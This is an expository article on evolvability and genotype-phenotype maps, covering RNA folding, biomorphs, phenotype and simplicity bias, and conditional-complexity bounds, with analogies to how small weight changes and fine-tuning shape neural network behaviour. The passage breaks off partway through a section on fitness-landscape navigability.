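# Evolvability and neural networks: which behaviours small weight changes make easy to acquire

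## Genotypes, phenotypes, weights and behaviours

Evolvability is the capacity of a living thing, or of any other system that varies, to produce new and potentially useful forms through small changes. A genotype is inherited information, such as a DNA sequence. A phenotype is what that information produces, such as the shape of a molecule, a trait of a body or a behaviour. Biologists study evolvability using the genotype-phenotype map, which assigns to each genotype the phenotype it produces. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019), the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen first distinguished genotype from phenotype, and he already saw that genes and traits do not correspond one to one.

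Artificial neural networks have a map of the same kind. A network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the input-output function that the network computes. In a language model, that function determines which text is likely to follow which prompt, so it is fair to call it the model's behaviour.

Random mutation produces some phenotypes far more often than others, and the present genotype determines which ones are only a few mutations away. For a neural network, the corresponding question is which behaviours a trained model can acquire through a small change to its weights. Biologists have studied their version of this question for decades and have some exact results. It is less clear how far these results apply to neural networks, mainly because training, unlike mutation, is directed towards an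 objective.

### RNA as a model map

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide: A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself where nucleotides pair up, and the pattern of pairs is its secondary structure. Software can predict the structure with the lowest free energy from the sequence alone, fast enough for researchers to do this for every possible short sequence. This has made RNA the standard test case, with the sequence as genotype and the structure as phenotype.

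There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of length 20. About a third of them don't fold, because the open strand has the lowest energy, according to *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness and Can Both Reduce and Enhance Evolvability* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016). The rest fold into only 11,218 structures, and 95% of them fold into about a tenth of those structures, according to *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues, 2014). The average structure has about 66 million sequences.

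All the genotypes that produce one phenotype make up its neutral set, and the unequal sizes of neutral sets are the map's phenotype bias. In RNA the bias gets stronger with length. Covering 95% of the folding sequences takes 47% of the structures at length 12, 23% at length 15 and 10% at length 20. It is much weaker in a simple lattice model of protein folding, where the same coverage takes 68% of the phenotypes. So the strength of the bias is something to measure for each map, and nobody should read it off from RNA. (Biological maps also tend to favour phenotypes with short descriptions, a separate regularity that goes by the name of simplicity bias.)

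The small change here is a point mutation, which swaps one nucleotide for one of the three others. A sequence of length 20 therefore has 60 neighbours, the sequences one mutation away. The mutational robustness of a genotype is the share of its neighbours that have the same phenotype. Its evolvability, in map studies, is the number of other phenotypes among those neighbours, whether or not they are useful. Günter Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, had used the word more strictly, for the ability of random variation to sometimes produce an improvement. Counting phenotypes is a proxy for that ability, with the advantage that a computer can do it exactly.

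### Weights and how training changes them

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a further number b (the bias, which is unrelated to phenotype bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. Large networks chain together many units. Similarly, in living cells, the DNA next to a gene binds a set of regulating molecules and encodes a function from combinations of signals to the gene's activity (Payne, Moore and Wagner, 2014). *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* (Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues, 2023) lists the weights of a gene regulatory network as one possible form of a genotype, in which case the map from genotype to phenotype differs from a neural network's map from weights to behaviour in little besides the physical material.

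They do differ in how the weights change. A developer trains a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and then lowering it by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each step moves all the weights at once, against their slopes:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here the learning rate η sets the step size. A mutation typically touches one place in the genotype and has no preferred direction; selection acts only on the result. A gradient step, by contrast, already contains information about which direction is better.

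Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further, by the same method, on a smaller, more specific set of data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, and training changes only those. B normally starts at zero, so the model initially computes the same function as before. A low-rank change can still be large, because the entries of BA can grow, so restricting the number of trainable numbers does not by itself keep the model close to its starting point in weight space.

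The vocabulary of neutral sets also applies to networks, but using it requires some extra choices. Weights are real numbers, so a neutral set usually contains infinitely many settings, and its size has to be defined as the probability that a random draw from a stated distribution lands in it. Robustness depends on how large a perturbation counts as one mutation. Researchers also have to decide when two functions count as the same, and in practice they check whether the outputs match on a fixed list of inputs. For large networks, they can only sample because there are too many possibilities to enumerate. Very small networks don't present these difficulties.

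### A network with 27 settings

A simple example is a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings, and each computes one of the 16 true-or-false functions of two inputs.

The 27 settings cover 13 of the 16 functions unevenly. "Always 0" has 12 settings, "always 1" has 4, and the other eleven functions have one each. XOR (true if exactly one input is 1) and its opposite, XNOR, have none, and a finer grid would not produce them. XOR needs b ≤ 0, w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Because b ≤ 0, w1 + w2 + b is at least as large, so the unit outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), where XOR requires 0. NAND is also missing, but only because the grid is coarse. Weights of −1 and −1 with b = 1.5 would produce it.

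A mutation here moves one parameter by one step, for example from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A setting has between three and six neighbours, because a parameter at the end of its range can move only one way. The whole map fits in a table.

| Function | Settings | Mean robustness of its settings | Other functions one mutation away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Always 1 | 4 | 0.52 | 8 |
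| OR | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| x1; x2 | 1 each | 0 | 4 each |
| NOT x1; NOT x2 | 1 each | 0 | 4 each |
| x1 AND NOT x2; x2 AND NOT x1 | 1 each | 0 | 3 each |
| x1 OR NOT x2; x2 OR NOT x1 | 1 each | 0 | 3 each |
| NOR | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The single setting for OR is w1 = 1, w2 = 1, b = 0, or (1, 1, 0) for short. Its four neighbours compute x1, x2, AND and "always 1", so every mutation produces a different new function. By contrast, (−1, −1, −1) and all three of its neighbours compute "always 0", so no mutation changes the function and the setting is fully robust.

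### How robust phenotypes can also be evolvable

Those two settings illustrate an old puzzle. Mutations that leave a system unchanged cannot produce anything new, so robustness should reduce evolvability, yet there was also evidence that robustness helps evolution. Andreas Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, resolved the conflict by distinguishing the properties of a single genotype from those of a phenotype with its whole neutral set, which earlier discussions had confused. A phenotype's robustness is the average robustness of its genotypes, and its evolvability is the number of other phenotypes one mutation away from at least one of them.

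Wagner studied RNA sequences of length 30, each of which has 90 neighbours. Across 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones tended to have fewer different structures among their neighbours (rank correlation −0.64). But across 25,000 structures (the phenotypes), with 100 sequences sampled for each, the more robust structures tended to be more evolvable (0.55).

Two facts about the map produce the reversal. First, neutral sets vary in size much more than sequences vary in robustness. In Wagner's sample, the frequency of structures varied by a factor of 1,600, and the robustness of sequences by a factor of only 37. Second, different sequences with the same structure have mostly different neighbourhoods. For the typical structure, pooling the neighbourhoods of 100 of its sequences and removing duplicates left about 60% of the structures found. If all the neighbourhoods had been the same, 1% would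 have been left. Each sequence in a large neutral set therefore has slightly fewer new structures near it, but the set as a whole has access to many more because it contains so many sequences with different neighbourhoods.

The threshold unit behaves the same way. "Always 0" is the most robust function in the table and also borders the most other functions, 9 out of a possible 12, even though four of its settings border none. One of those four is (−1, −1, −1). Raising w1, then w2, then b by one step each leads from there to (0, 0, 0), and the function remains "always 0" at every step. At (0, 0, 0), a single further mutation gives x1, x2 or "always 1".

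Wagner's evidence that robustness and evolvability are positively correlated for phenotypes is weaker than the correlation suggests. Nobody could list a complete neutral set at length 30, so Wagner estimated a structure's evolvability by counting the different structures around the 100 sampled sequences and multiplying that count by the structure's frequency. Frequency itself rises with robustness (0.64), so the multiplication produces some of the correlation. Greenbury and colleagues avoided this problem by enumerating all RNA sequences of length 12, as well as a model in which square tiles assemble into shapes. In both, they found the same negative relation between robustness and evolvability for genotypes and positive relation for phenotypes.

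A neutral set is only useful to a population that can move around in it. Wagner tested whether populations would move far enough by starting groups of 500 identical sequences on two structures, one common and one about a thousand times rarer. Each sequence mutated once per generation, and any that lost the structure were replaced. After ten generations, the populations with the common structure had on average 2,118 different structures within one mutation, compared with 874 for those with the rare structure. This is because fewer mutants of a robust phenotype die, so the population spreads out faster. Across 4,000 structures, the relation was in the same direction but modest (0.27).

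Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, think such different maps behave alike because most genotypes are divided into parts that determine the phenotype and parts that are free to vary. They built a minimal map with this division. A genotype is a string of 0s and 1s in which everything up to the first "11" codes for the phenotype and the rest has no effect. If the coding part has length l in a string of length L, robustness is 1 − l/L and the frequency of the phenotype is 2^(−l), so robustness rises with the logarithm of frequency, roughly as in RNA. Most new phenotypes come from mutations that break the "11". These mutations turn sequence that had been free to drift into coding sequence, so the new phenotype depends on what had accumulated there.

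The threshold unit also has a simple version of this mechanism. While b is −1, the weights w1 and w2 can change with almost no effect on behaviour, because eight of their nine combinations give "always 0". If b then rises to 0, the unit computes x1, x2, x1 AND NOT x2, x2 AND NOT x1, or still "always 0", depending on where w1 and w2 had drifted.

### Where the argument weakens

Wagner's counts treat every mutation as equally likely. In real genomes some nucleotide swaps are more frequent than others, and Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, repeated the analysis with realistic rates. The average robustness of a sequence rose from 0.42 to 0.48 and its average evolvability fell from 0.28 to 0.25. Robustness and evolvability were still positively correlated for phenotypes, but the correlation dropped from 0.68 to 0.49, and to 0.39 when they exaggerated the differences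 in rates. This is relevant to neural networks because training is far more likely to change the weights in some directions than in others.

The result also depends on the definition of evolvability. Greenbury and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that evolvability does not track robustness in RNA if it means the chance that two mutations which change the phenotype lead to two different phenotypes. They also mention a study of evolving populations in which more robustness could help or hurt, depending on how much there already was. The argument compares phenotypes within one map, so it does not show that a map with more robustness on average offers more novelty. A map could be robust simply because most changes do nothing.

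Greenbury and colleagues (2016) made the most thorough study of genetic correlations, their term for any way in which a genotype's neighbours differ from a random selection of genotypes. They compared real maps with scrambled ones, which keep the size of every neutral set but scatter its members at random. In a scrambled map, a phenotype's robustness equals its frequency. In the real maps, robustness was far higher than frequency, by several orders of magnitude for rare phenotypes. Likewise, in the threshold unit "always 1" has 15% of the settings but a robustness of 0.52. The biologist John Maynard Smith had a word game that illustrates the effect, in which players change one letter at a time and every step must be a word. Only 4,175 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings are English words, so a random string should have slightly less than one word among its 100 neighbours. An actual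 word has about 11, which is why one can get from WORD to GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE.

Clustering of this kind raises evolvability because it keeps neutral sets connected. Roughly, a neutral set forms large connected regions once its members have on average more than one neighbour inside the set. For RNA of length 55, that requires a robustness of about 0.006. The average structure at that length has a frequency of about 10^−13, so in a scrambled map its sequences would be isolated, with no neutral neighbours to drift to. In the actual map, the estimated average robustness is 0.14, well above the threshold. Mohanty and colleagues proved that robustness also has an upper limit. For sequences of length ℓ from an alphabet of k letters, a phenotype of frequency f cannot have a robustness above 1 + log_k(f)/ℓ. For a one-in-a-million structure at length 20, the limit is about 0.50. Many connected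 pieces of neutral sets in short RNA reach the maximum for their size.

Another correlation helps too. Sequences that fold have fewer non-folding neighbours than chance would predict, so fewer mutations go to waste.

Other correlations work against evolvability. If a structure appears once among the neighbours of a sequence, it tends to appear there several times, so it is absent from more neighbourhoods than its frequency suggests. For one pair of common structures at length 20, a sequence with the first structure had a 0.12 chance of having at least one neighbour with the second, compared with 0.20 if neighbours were drawn independently. Neutral neighbours also tend to have similar neighbourhoods, so a small neutral step leads to fewer new structures than a jump to a distant member of the same neutral set. Greenbury and colleagues cite a transfer RNA of 76 nucleotides for which a random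 walk through the neutral set met only about 20 new structures per step, although each sequence has 228 neighbours. These correlations lengthen the search for phenotypes on the border of a neutral set but have little effect on how many there are.

A phenotype's evolvability is a property of its whole neutral set, which a population can spread through over many generations. Fine-tuning a neural network, however, starts from one setting of the weights. Unless something first moves the weights through the neutral set, the relevant figures are those for single genotypes, where greater robustness goes with lower evolvability.

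### Three senses of "easy"

A phenotype or a behaviour can be "easy" to reach in at least three different senses, and a result about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

A behaviour can be easy in the sense that it is common overall, taking up a large share of the whole weight space. Of the 27 settings, 12 produce "always 0" and only one produces OR.

A behaviour can be common nearby, meaning that it takes up a large share of the neighbourhood of the present weights. A unit that computes AND has only three neighbouring functions, and OR is one of them. A unit that computes OR has four, and "always 0" is not among them, although it is the most common function overall.

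A behaviour can also be quick to train, meaning that the training algorithm reaches it from the current weights by a short path. This depends on the algorithm and its loss as well as on the map from weights to behaviours.

On average, the first two are more closely related than the toy example suggests. When Greenbury and colleagues averaged over the whole neutral set of a common RNA structure, the chance that a mutation led to some other structure was close to that structure's frequency in the entire map. This fails for a single sequence because of the clumping, but the overall share matters again in long searches. Wagner took random pairs of RNA structures and mutated a sequence with the first structure until it had the second, rejecting any mutation that took it further from the target. The robustness of the starting sequence and the distance between the two structures made almost no difference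 to the number of steps. The only factor with a moderate effect was the target's frequency, with rare structures taking longer to find. The typical walk passed through 63 other structures, which explains why the starting point mattered so little. In a short search, or a short fine-tuning run, the influence of the starting point has much less time to fade.

A search also may not take a path that exists. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) make this point at length in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review of how populations move towards fitter genotypes. In one bacterial enzyme, five mutations together give strong resistance to an antibiotic. They can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. In Biomorphs, a computer model of developing two-dimensional shapes, uphill paths to a chosen target usually existed, but very few simulated populations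 reached it. About 68% of the walks stopped at a local peak, and the other 32% were still moving between equally fit genotypes after a million steps.

If fitness values are random, a connected neutral set with higher evolvability is less likely to be a dead end. Suppose that single mutations from the set can reach ε other phenotypes. The set is a dead end only if its own phenotype is the fittest of the ε + 1, which has a probability of 1/(ε + 1). This probability is one in ten for "always 0", which has nine neighbouring functions, and one in three for AND, which has two.

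Gradient descent searches differently again, as the threshold unit shows. Gradients need smooth outputs, so we replace the hard threshold with an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and let the parameters take any real value. We start at (0, 0, 0) and use the standard loss for yes-or-no answers. OR is not one mutation away from this starting point, but gradient descent reaches it in several steps. The first step raises w1, w2 and b equally, which makes the output "always 1" when rounded to 0 or 1. Later steps push b below zero while w1 and w2 keep growing, and the rounded output becomes OR. If we train the unit on XOR from the same start, the weights don't change, because the contributions of the four examples cancel and the gradient is zero.

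## Why mutation favours simple and similar phenotypes

Natural selection can only act on the phenotypes that mutation produces. If a mediocre phenotype appears a thousand times before an excellent one first appears, the mediocre one may already be fixed, meaning that practically the whole population has it. Which phenotype becomes fixed therefore depends on how fit each candidate is and how often mutation produces it.

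### Frequent phenotypes arrive first

Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in RNA in *The Ascent of the Abundant*. They predicted the structure of every sequence of 12 nucleotides and found 59 structures. They then simulated populations of 1,000 molecules whose fitness rose with their similarity to a target structure. They used 20 starting sequences for each of ten structures and ran each one towards each of twelve targets, for a total of 2,400 runs of a million generations each. The most common target was the predicted structure of 218,576 sequences, and the rarest was that of 109.

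Populations reached a target more often when more sequences produced it (correlation 0.76). The abundance of the starting structure made no difference (correlation −0.02). In the failed runs, the target never appeared, rather than appearing and losing to competitors, and the populations had mostly settled on structures more abundant than the target. Successful runs took about 340,000 generations on average, so some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more time.

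These results complicate Wagner's argument that large neutral sets help evolution. Common structures border more structures than rare ones do, but Cowperthwaite and colleagues found that mutations reach those neighbours less evenly, and that most mutations that change a common structure produce another common one. A population on a large neutral set can therefore reach many structures by mutation, but it mostly reaches the same few.

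Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out how long a population has to wait for a particular phenotype. Suppose that N individuals all have phenotype q, that each genotype has L sites, and that each site mutates with a small probability μ per generation. The population then produces about NLμ mutants per generation. Let φ be the share of mutations from q that lead to phenotype p, averaged over the neutral set of q. On average, NLμφ individuals with phenotype p appear per generation, and the probability that none has appeared after T generations is exp(−NLμφT). Setting this to one half gives the median waiting time:

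T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

If one phenotype's φ is a thousandth of another's, it takes a thousand times as long to appear. This formula assumes a diverse population. If mutations are so rare that all members of the population have the same genotype, a large population doesn't find new phenotypes any faster than a somewhat smaller one, because its members all have the same neighbours. In that case, (k − 1)Lρ replaces N in the formula, where k is the number of letters in the alphabet and ρ is the robustness of q. Robustness then shortens the wait, because the population drifts to new genotypes more quickly. The waiting time is still proportional to 1/φ.

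In RNA, φ is roughly proportional to the target's frequency in the whole map, so structures that differ hugely in frequency also differ hugely in how long they take to appear. Schaper and Louis simulated 100 sequences of length 20 that started with the third most common structure. Single mutations from its neutral set could reach 8,638 other structures. The most frequent of them appeared after about a thousand generations, but 3,705 had not appeared after two billion. They estimated that finding them all would take more than 10^13 generations.

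In the next test, the population started on a structure of length 12, with two fitter structures competing to replace it. From the starting structure, 6.7% of mutations led to one of them and 0.15% to the other, a ratio of about 45 to 1. No single mutation led from either fitter structure to the other. The structure that mutations produced more often was much more likely to become fixed, even when the rarer one was much fitter.

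Fitness does little to compensate for rarity. By a standard approximation, a new mutant with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about 2s, so the rare structure would need about 45 times the advantage of the frequent one to have an even chance of becoming fixed first. Low diversity can also favour the frequent structure, because the population stays on one genotype for a long time. If the frequent structure is a neighbour of that genotype, mutation produces it repeatedly in quick succession.

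Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, ran a similar competition in Biomorphs, the model of developing shapes that Richard Dawkins devised to demonstrate the power of selection. A biomorph's genotype is a list of nine whole numbers. Eight set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets how many times it branches as it grows. A mutation raises or lowers one number by one. Martin and colleagues drew the shapes for all 46 million genotypes within a limited range and treated two shapes as the same phenotype if they matched on a 30 × 30 pixel grid. This gave about 9.8 million phenotypes, whose neutral sets differed in size by more than six orders of magnitude.

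Each population had 500 members and could move from the starting shape to either of two fitter shapes, one of which mutation produced about 50 times as often as the other. All other shapes were lethal. In 1,000 runs for each combination of fitness values, the more common shape usually became fixed before the rarer, fitter one appeared. Making the rarer shape even fitter would not have changed this, because a phenotype's fitness does not affect when it first appears.

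Both competitions were set up to make the effect visible, with two peaks of very unequal frequency and no direct route between them. They show that frequency can outweigh fitness, but not how often it does so in nature. The effect has to be weak for phenotypes with very few genotypes. About 9 million of the biomorph phenotypes have only two genotypes each. Together, the two genotypes have at most 36 possible mutations, which typically lead to at least ten different shapes, so none of these shapes can be thousands of times likelier than another. The same is true of any single genotype with few neighbours. Differences of many orders of magnitude appear only in averages over a large neutral set.

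Natural RNA fits the pattern. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of functional RNA molecules of length 126 that considered only the rough outline of each structure. The database contained 68 outlines, all among the 96 most frequent of about 10^12 possible ones. Selection still had to pick useful sequences, but it found them within a tiny and predictable part of what is possible. A competing explanation is that common structures are also stable and that selection favoured stability. Cowperthwaite and colleagues tested this on 239 families of natural RNA, using a simple measure of a structure's likely abundance. This measure correctly distinguished a natural sequence from a shuffled one 82% of the time, compared with 62% for stability. Abundance and stability may both have contributed.

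If frequency has this much influence, history should matter less. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* contrasts RNA with the five digits of vertebrate limbs, which probably result from an accident of ancestry. If evolution started again, the number of digits might differ, but the same spectrum of RNA shapes should appear.

### Why frequent phenotypes are simple

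The frequent phenotypes have short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A string that repeats "01" 500 times has 1,000 characters, but the instruction that produces it, "print '01' 500 times;", has only 21. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

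Martin and colleagues explain the connection to probability by adapting the image of a monkey at a typewriter. If the typewriter has M keys, the monkey types a given string of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M^1000. If it types into a computer that runs whatever it types, it can produce the repeating string by typing only the 21-character instruction, which has probability 1/M^21. Genotypes are more like instructions than finished text, because development or folding turns them into phenotypes.

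Leonid Levin proved an exact version of this in 1974, known as the coding theorem. It concerns a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, which receives random bits as its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with a probability of 2^(−n), so the shortest program for x already gives x a probability of 2^(−K(x)). Levin showed that all the other programs for x together raise this by at most a constant factor:

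P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

Here O(1) stands for a quantity that stays below a fixed limit, whatever x is. Cells are not universal computers, and no algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. For real maps, researchers therefore use a weaker statement:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is now the probability that a random genotype has phenotype x. K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, usually from a Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which shortens data by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. The constants a and b may depend on the map but not on x. If the estimates are rescaled to run from zero to log2 of the number of phenotypes, the default prediction is a = 1 and b = 0.

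The bound comes from an argument about codes. Anyone who knows the map can in principle calculate the frequency of every phenotype and give the frequent ones short codewords, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. With the best such code, a phenotype of probability P gets a codeword of about log2(1/P) bits, or about 10 bits if its probability is one in a thousand. The codeword and a description of the map are enough to reconstruct the phenotype. So if the map has a short description, a frequent phenotype must have one too.

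The formula gives only an upper limit because a simple phenotype can still be rare if the particular map makes it hard to produce. In the threshold unit with 27 settings, "always 1" is as simple as "always 0" but has only a third as many settings. Among the biomorphs, Martin and colleagues found simple shapes that were rare, but no complex shapes that were frequent. Many phenotypes lie far below the limit, but they account for little of the total probability, so a randomly chosen genotype is likely to produce a phenotype whose probability is close to the limit.

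Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, list the conditions under which researchers expect simplicity bias. There should be many phenotypes and far more genotypes than phenotypes. The rule that maps genotypes to phenotypes should be simple, since otherwise a phenotype's complexity could come from the rule. The map should also not produce patterns like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compression algorithm. These conditions are not strictly necessary, and meeting them does not guarantee simplicity bias. The phenotype also has to be a discrete shape or pattern, because it makes no sense to compress a single measurement such as a person's height.

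The theory also assumes that each genotype always gives the same phenotype, but phenotype bias itself doesn't depend on this. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports this bias for RNA, lattice proteins and self-assembling tiles when one genotype can produce several phenotypes with different probabilities.

Simplicity bias has been found in RNA, protein complexes, gene regulation and other systems, including deep neural networks. Biomorphs show one way it arises. If the ninth gene has a low value, growth stops early and some of the other genes have no effect. The shape is then simple because it has few lines, and frequent because each unused gene can take any of seven values, which multiplies the size of the neutral set by seven. Greenbury and Ahnert proposed this division into constrained and free parts. It explains only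 part of the bias, which remained when Martin and colleagues held the ninth gene constant. For instance, many combinations of overlapping lines can produce a vertical line, but most shapes require lines with particular proportions.

Even with this bias, random mutations may not usually produce simple phenotypes. Each complex phenotype is improbable, but there are many more complex phenotypes than simple ones, and the two effects can roughly cancel. Complexity can still increase if selection favours it. Experiments on mouse tooth development suggest that mutations simplify teeth more often than they make them more complex, yet the teeth of most mammalian groups have become more complex over evolutionary time.

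### Why a mutation tends to produce something similar

The unconditional bound is for genotypes drawn at random from the whole map. A mutation starts from a genotype that already has some phenotype x, and knowing x can make another phenotype y much easier to describe. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it has x as an input. The code argument works as before, except that the codewords now go to the phenotypes that mutations from x produce. If P(x→y) is the probability that a random mutation of a random genotype with phenotype x gives phenotype y, the result is:

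P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

In practice, researchers estimate the conditional complexity by compressing x and y together and subtracting what x costs alone:

K(y|x) = K(xy) − K(x)

Here xy is the two strings written one after the other. A toy compressor shows how this works. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each made of the longest stretch that occurred earlier plus the next letter. The last piece may lack that extra letter. The complexity is the number of pieces. The starting phenotype x, KDTBRMFW, has complexity 8 because no letter repeats.

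| Target y | K(y) | K(xy) | K(y\|x) | Upper limit with a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDTBRMFW (unchanged) | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1/2 |
| KDTARMFW (one letter changed) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| AAAAAAAA | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| HPVCJZLS | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1/256 |

The second target is as complex as the start, but it is cheap because the compressor can copy "KDT", add an A and copy "RMFW". The string of As has nothing in common with the start and is just as cheap, because it is simple in itself. Only the last target is expensive, being both complex and different. So a target can be easy to reach for either of two reasons: it is simple, or it resembles what is already there. (For a language model, x would be its present behaviour and y the behaviour that fine-tuning is meant to produce.)

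The upper limit is highest for the unchanged phenotype, because describing a phenotype takes very little information when that same phenotype is already given. The bound therefore allows most mutations to have no effect on the phenotype, which suggests an explanation for the high robustness of biological maps. But it doesn't show that robustness must be high, since low robustness would satisfy an upper limit equally well.

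The conditional bound is useful only for one mutation or a few. An RNA sequence of length 40 has 120 possible single mutations, so specifying one takes about 7 bits. Ten simultaneous mutations can occur in about 5 × 10^13 ways, so specifying one set takes about 45 bits, and specifying a new sequence takes 80. As the number of mutations grows, the genotype retains less of its starting point, until it is effectively a random draw from the whole map. Knowing x then no longer helps to predict y, and the unconditional bound applies again.

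In small maps, a few mutations can link a phenotype to nearly all the others. In the RNA map of length 12, Cowperthwaite and colleagues found that a structure borders on average 42.7 of the 58 other structures if one mutation is allowed, 53.6 with up to two and 57.2 with up to three.

### Tests on RNA and proteins

Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022) derived the conditional bound in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations* and tested it on two kinds of molecule. For RNA, they generated a random sequence of length 40, predicted its structure and collected many other sequences with the same structure. They then made one random mutation in each and recorded the new structures.

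The highest probabilities fell with conditional complexity almost exactly as predicted. The best-fitting line had a = 1.1 and b = 0, compared with the default of a = 1 and b = 0. The complexity of the new structure alone was a poor predictor, so predictions had to account for the starting structure too.

A more practical test, which doesn't require knowing a or b, is to take two possible outcomes and predict that the one with lower conditional complexity is more probable. This prediction was right for 86% of pairs when outcomes were drawn in proportion to how often mutation produces them, and for 79% when all outcomes were equally likely to be drawn.

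The protein was a 20-amino-acid stretch of an antibody against a coronavirus. Its phenotype was a string marking each amino acid as part of a helix, sheet or coil. The betting results were similar, at 79% and 77%, but the predicted limit was less accurate (the best fit had a = 1.6 and b = −2). The complexity of the new structure alone did nearly as well as the conditional complexity. That makes sense because the starting structure was three sheet positions followed by 17 coil positions, and there is little to copy from such a simple string.

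Another reason to give the protein result less weight is that the structures came from a machine-learning program trained on natural proteins, and its predictions for mutants are uncertain. Both molecules also had many outcomes with low conditional complexity but low probability, far below the limit, and the theory gives no useful estimate for those.

### Tests on five further maps

RNA and protein structures depend on their sequences fairly directly. In 2025, Dingle and colleagues turned to five other maps, some of them much less direct:

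- a set of equations for a daily biological rhythm, with 15 parameters as the genotype and the rises and falls of a chemical's concentration as the phenotype;
- an abstract model of gene regulation that multiplies a string of 15 zeros and ones by a random matrix and records which results are positive;
- a simulation of how seals' teeth develop, with complexity measured either by the number of cusps or by the number of differently oriented patches on the surface;
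- square tiles that assemble themselves into shapes called polyominoes;
- proteins folding on a grid, with only two kinds of amino acid.

They distinguished three levels of success. At Level I, transitions become less probable as conditional complexity rises. Level II also requires the highest probabilities to fall along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. At Level III, the theory must also predict the slope of that line. The table counts each starting phenotype once and gives the share that passed each level, out of those that passed the previous one.

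| Map | Level I: falling trend | Level II: straight upper edge | Level III: correct slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| Random matrix | 88% | 54% | 68% |
| Teeth, by cusps | 92% | 100% | unclear |
| Teeth, by surface patches | 92% | 83% | unclear |
| Polyominoes | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| Grid proteins | 49% | 47% | 94% |

The trend is well supported for the first three maps, but the slope is not. For the daily rhythm, the success rate at Level III drops from 63% to 14% when each phenotype is weighted by the number of its genotypes in the sample. For the teeth, the paper's text and tables give different rates for cusps, 57% in one place and 91% in another. Predicting the slope requires knowing how many phenotypes are within reach and how complex the simplest and most complex of them are, which is often hard to estimate. Without the slope, we can still use the bound to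 rank outcomes, but not to estimate how probable they are.

The 94% for grid proteins is misleading because the data formed two clusters, one of simple, probable outcomes and one of complex, improbable ones, with almost nothing in between. A straight line fits two such clusters well whatever the true relationship is, and Dingle and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The grid-protein map also has little phenotype bias overall, which left little to explain by simplicity. The polyomino map has only 22 shapes, which hardly meets the condition that there should be many phenotypes.

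The random matrix map is the most informative case. It has no simplicity bias when genotypes are drawn at random. According to the theory, this is because the matrix has 225 random entries and a genotype has only 15 digits, so most of the information in a phenotype comes from the map. Single mutations still favoured phenotypes with low conditional complexity, though only weakly (average correlation −0.21).

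The difference arises because a mutation switches one digit of the genotype on or off, which adds or subtracts one column of the matrix. The entries of a column are −1, 0 or 1, so each sum changes by at most one, and only the sums next to the threshold can change sign. The new phenotype therefore resembles the old one, even though neither is simple. The conditions for a map to favour similar phenotypes are weaker than those for it to favour simple ones. A small change to the genotype only has to leave most of the process that produces the phenotype unchanged.

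All these tests treat every mutation as equally likely and leave out selection. They show which phenotypes mutation tends to produce, but that only partly determines which ones a population ends up with.

### When a population can climb without crossing a valley

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which genotypes are locations and fitness is height. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population can move uphill or along level ground but can't cross a valley. A landscape's navigability is the probability that a random starting point has a path to the highest peak with no downhill steps.

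Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, asked which features of a map make its landscapes navigable. They took nine maps, including RNA, grid proteins and polyominoes, and gave each phenotype a random fitness. They collapsed each connected piece of a neutral set into a single point, since a population can move within it without changing fitness. For each map, they repeated this with 500 random fitness assignments and looked for paths from ten starting phenotypes each time.

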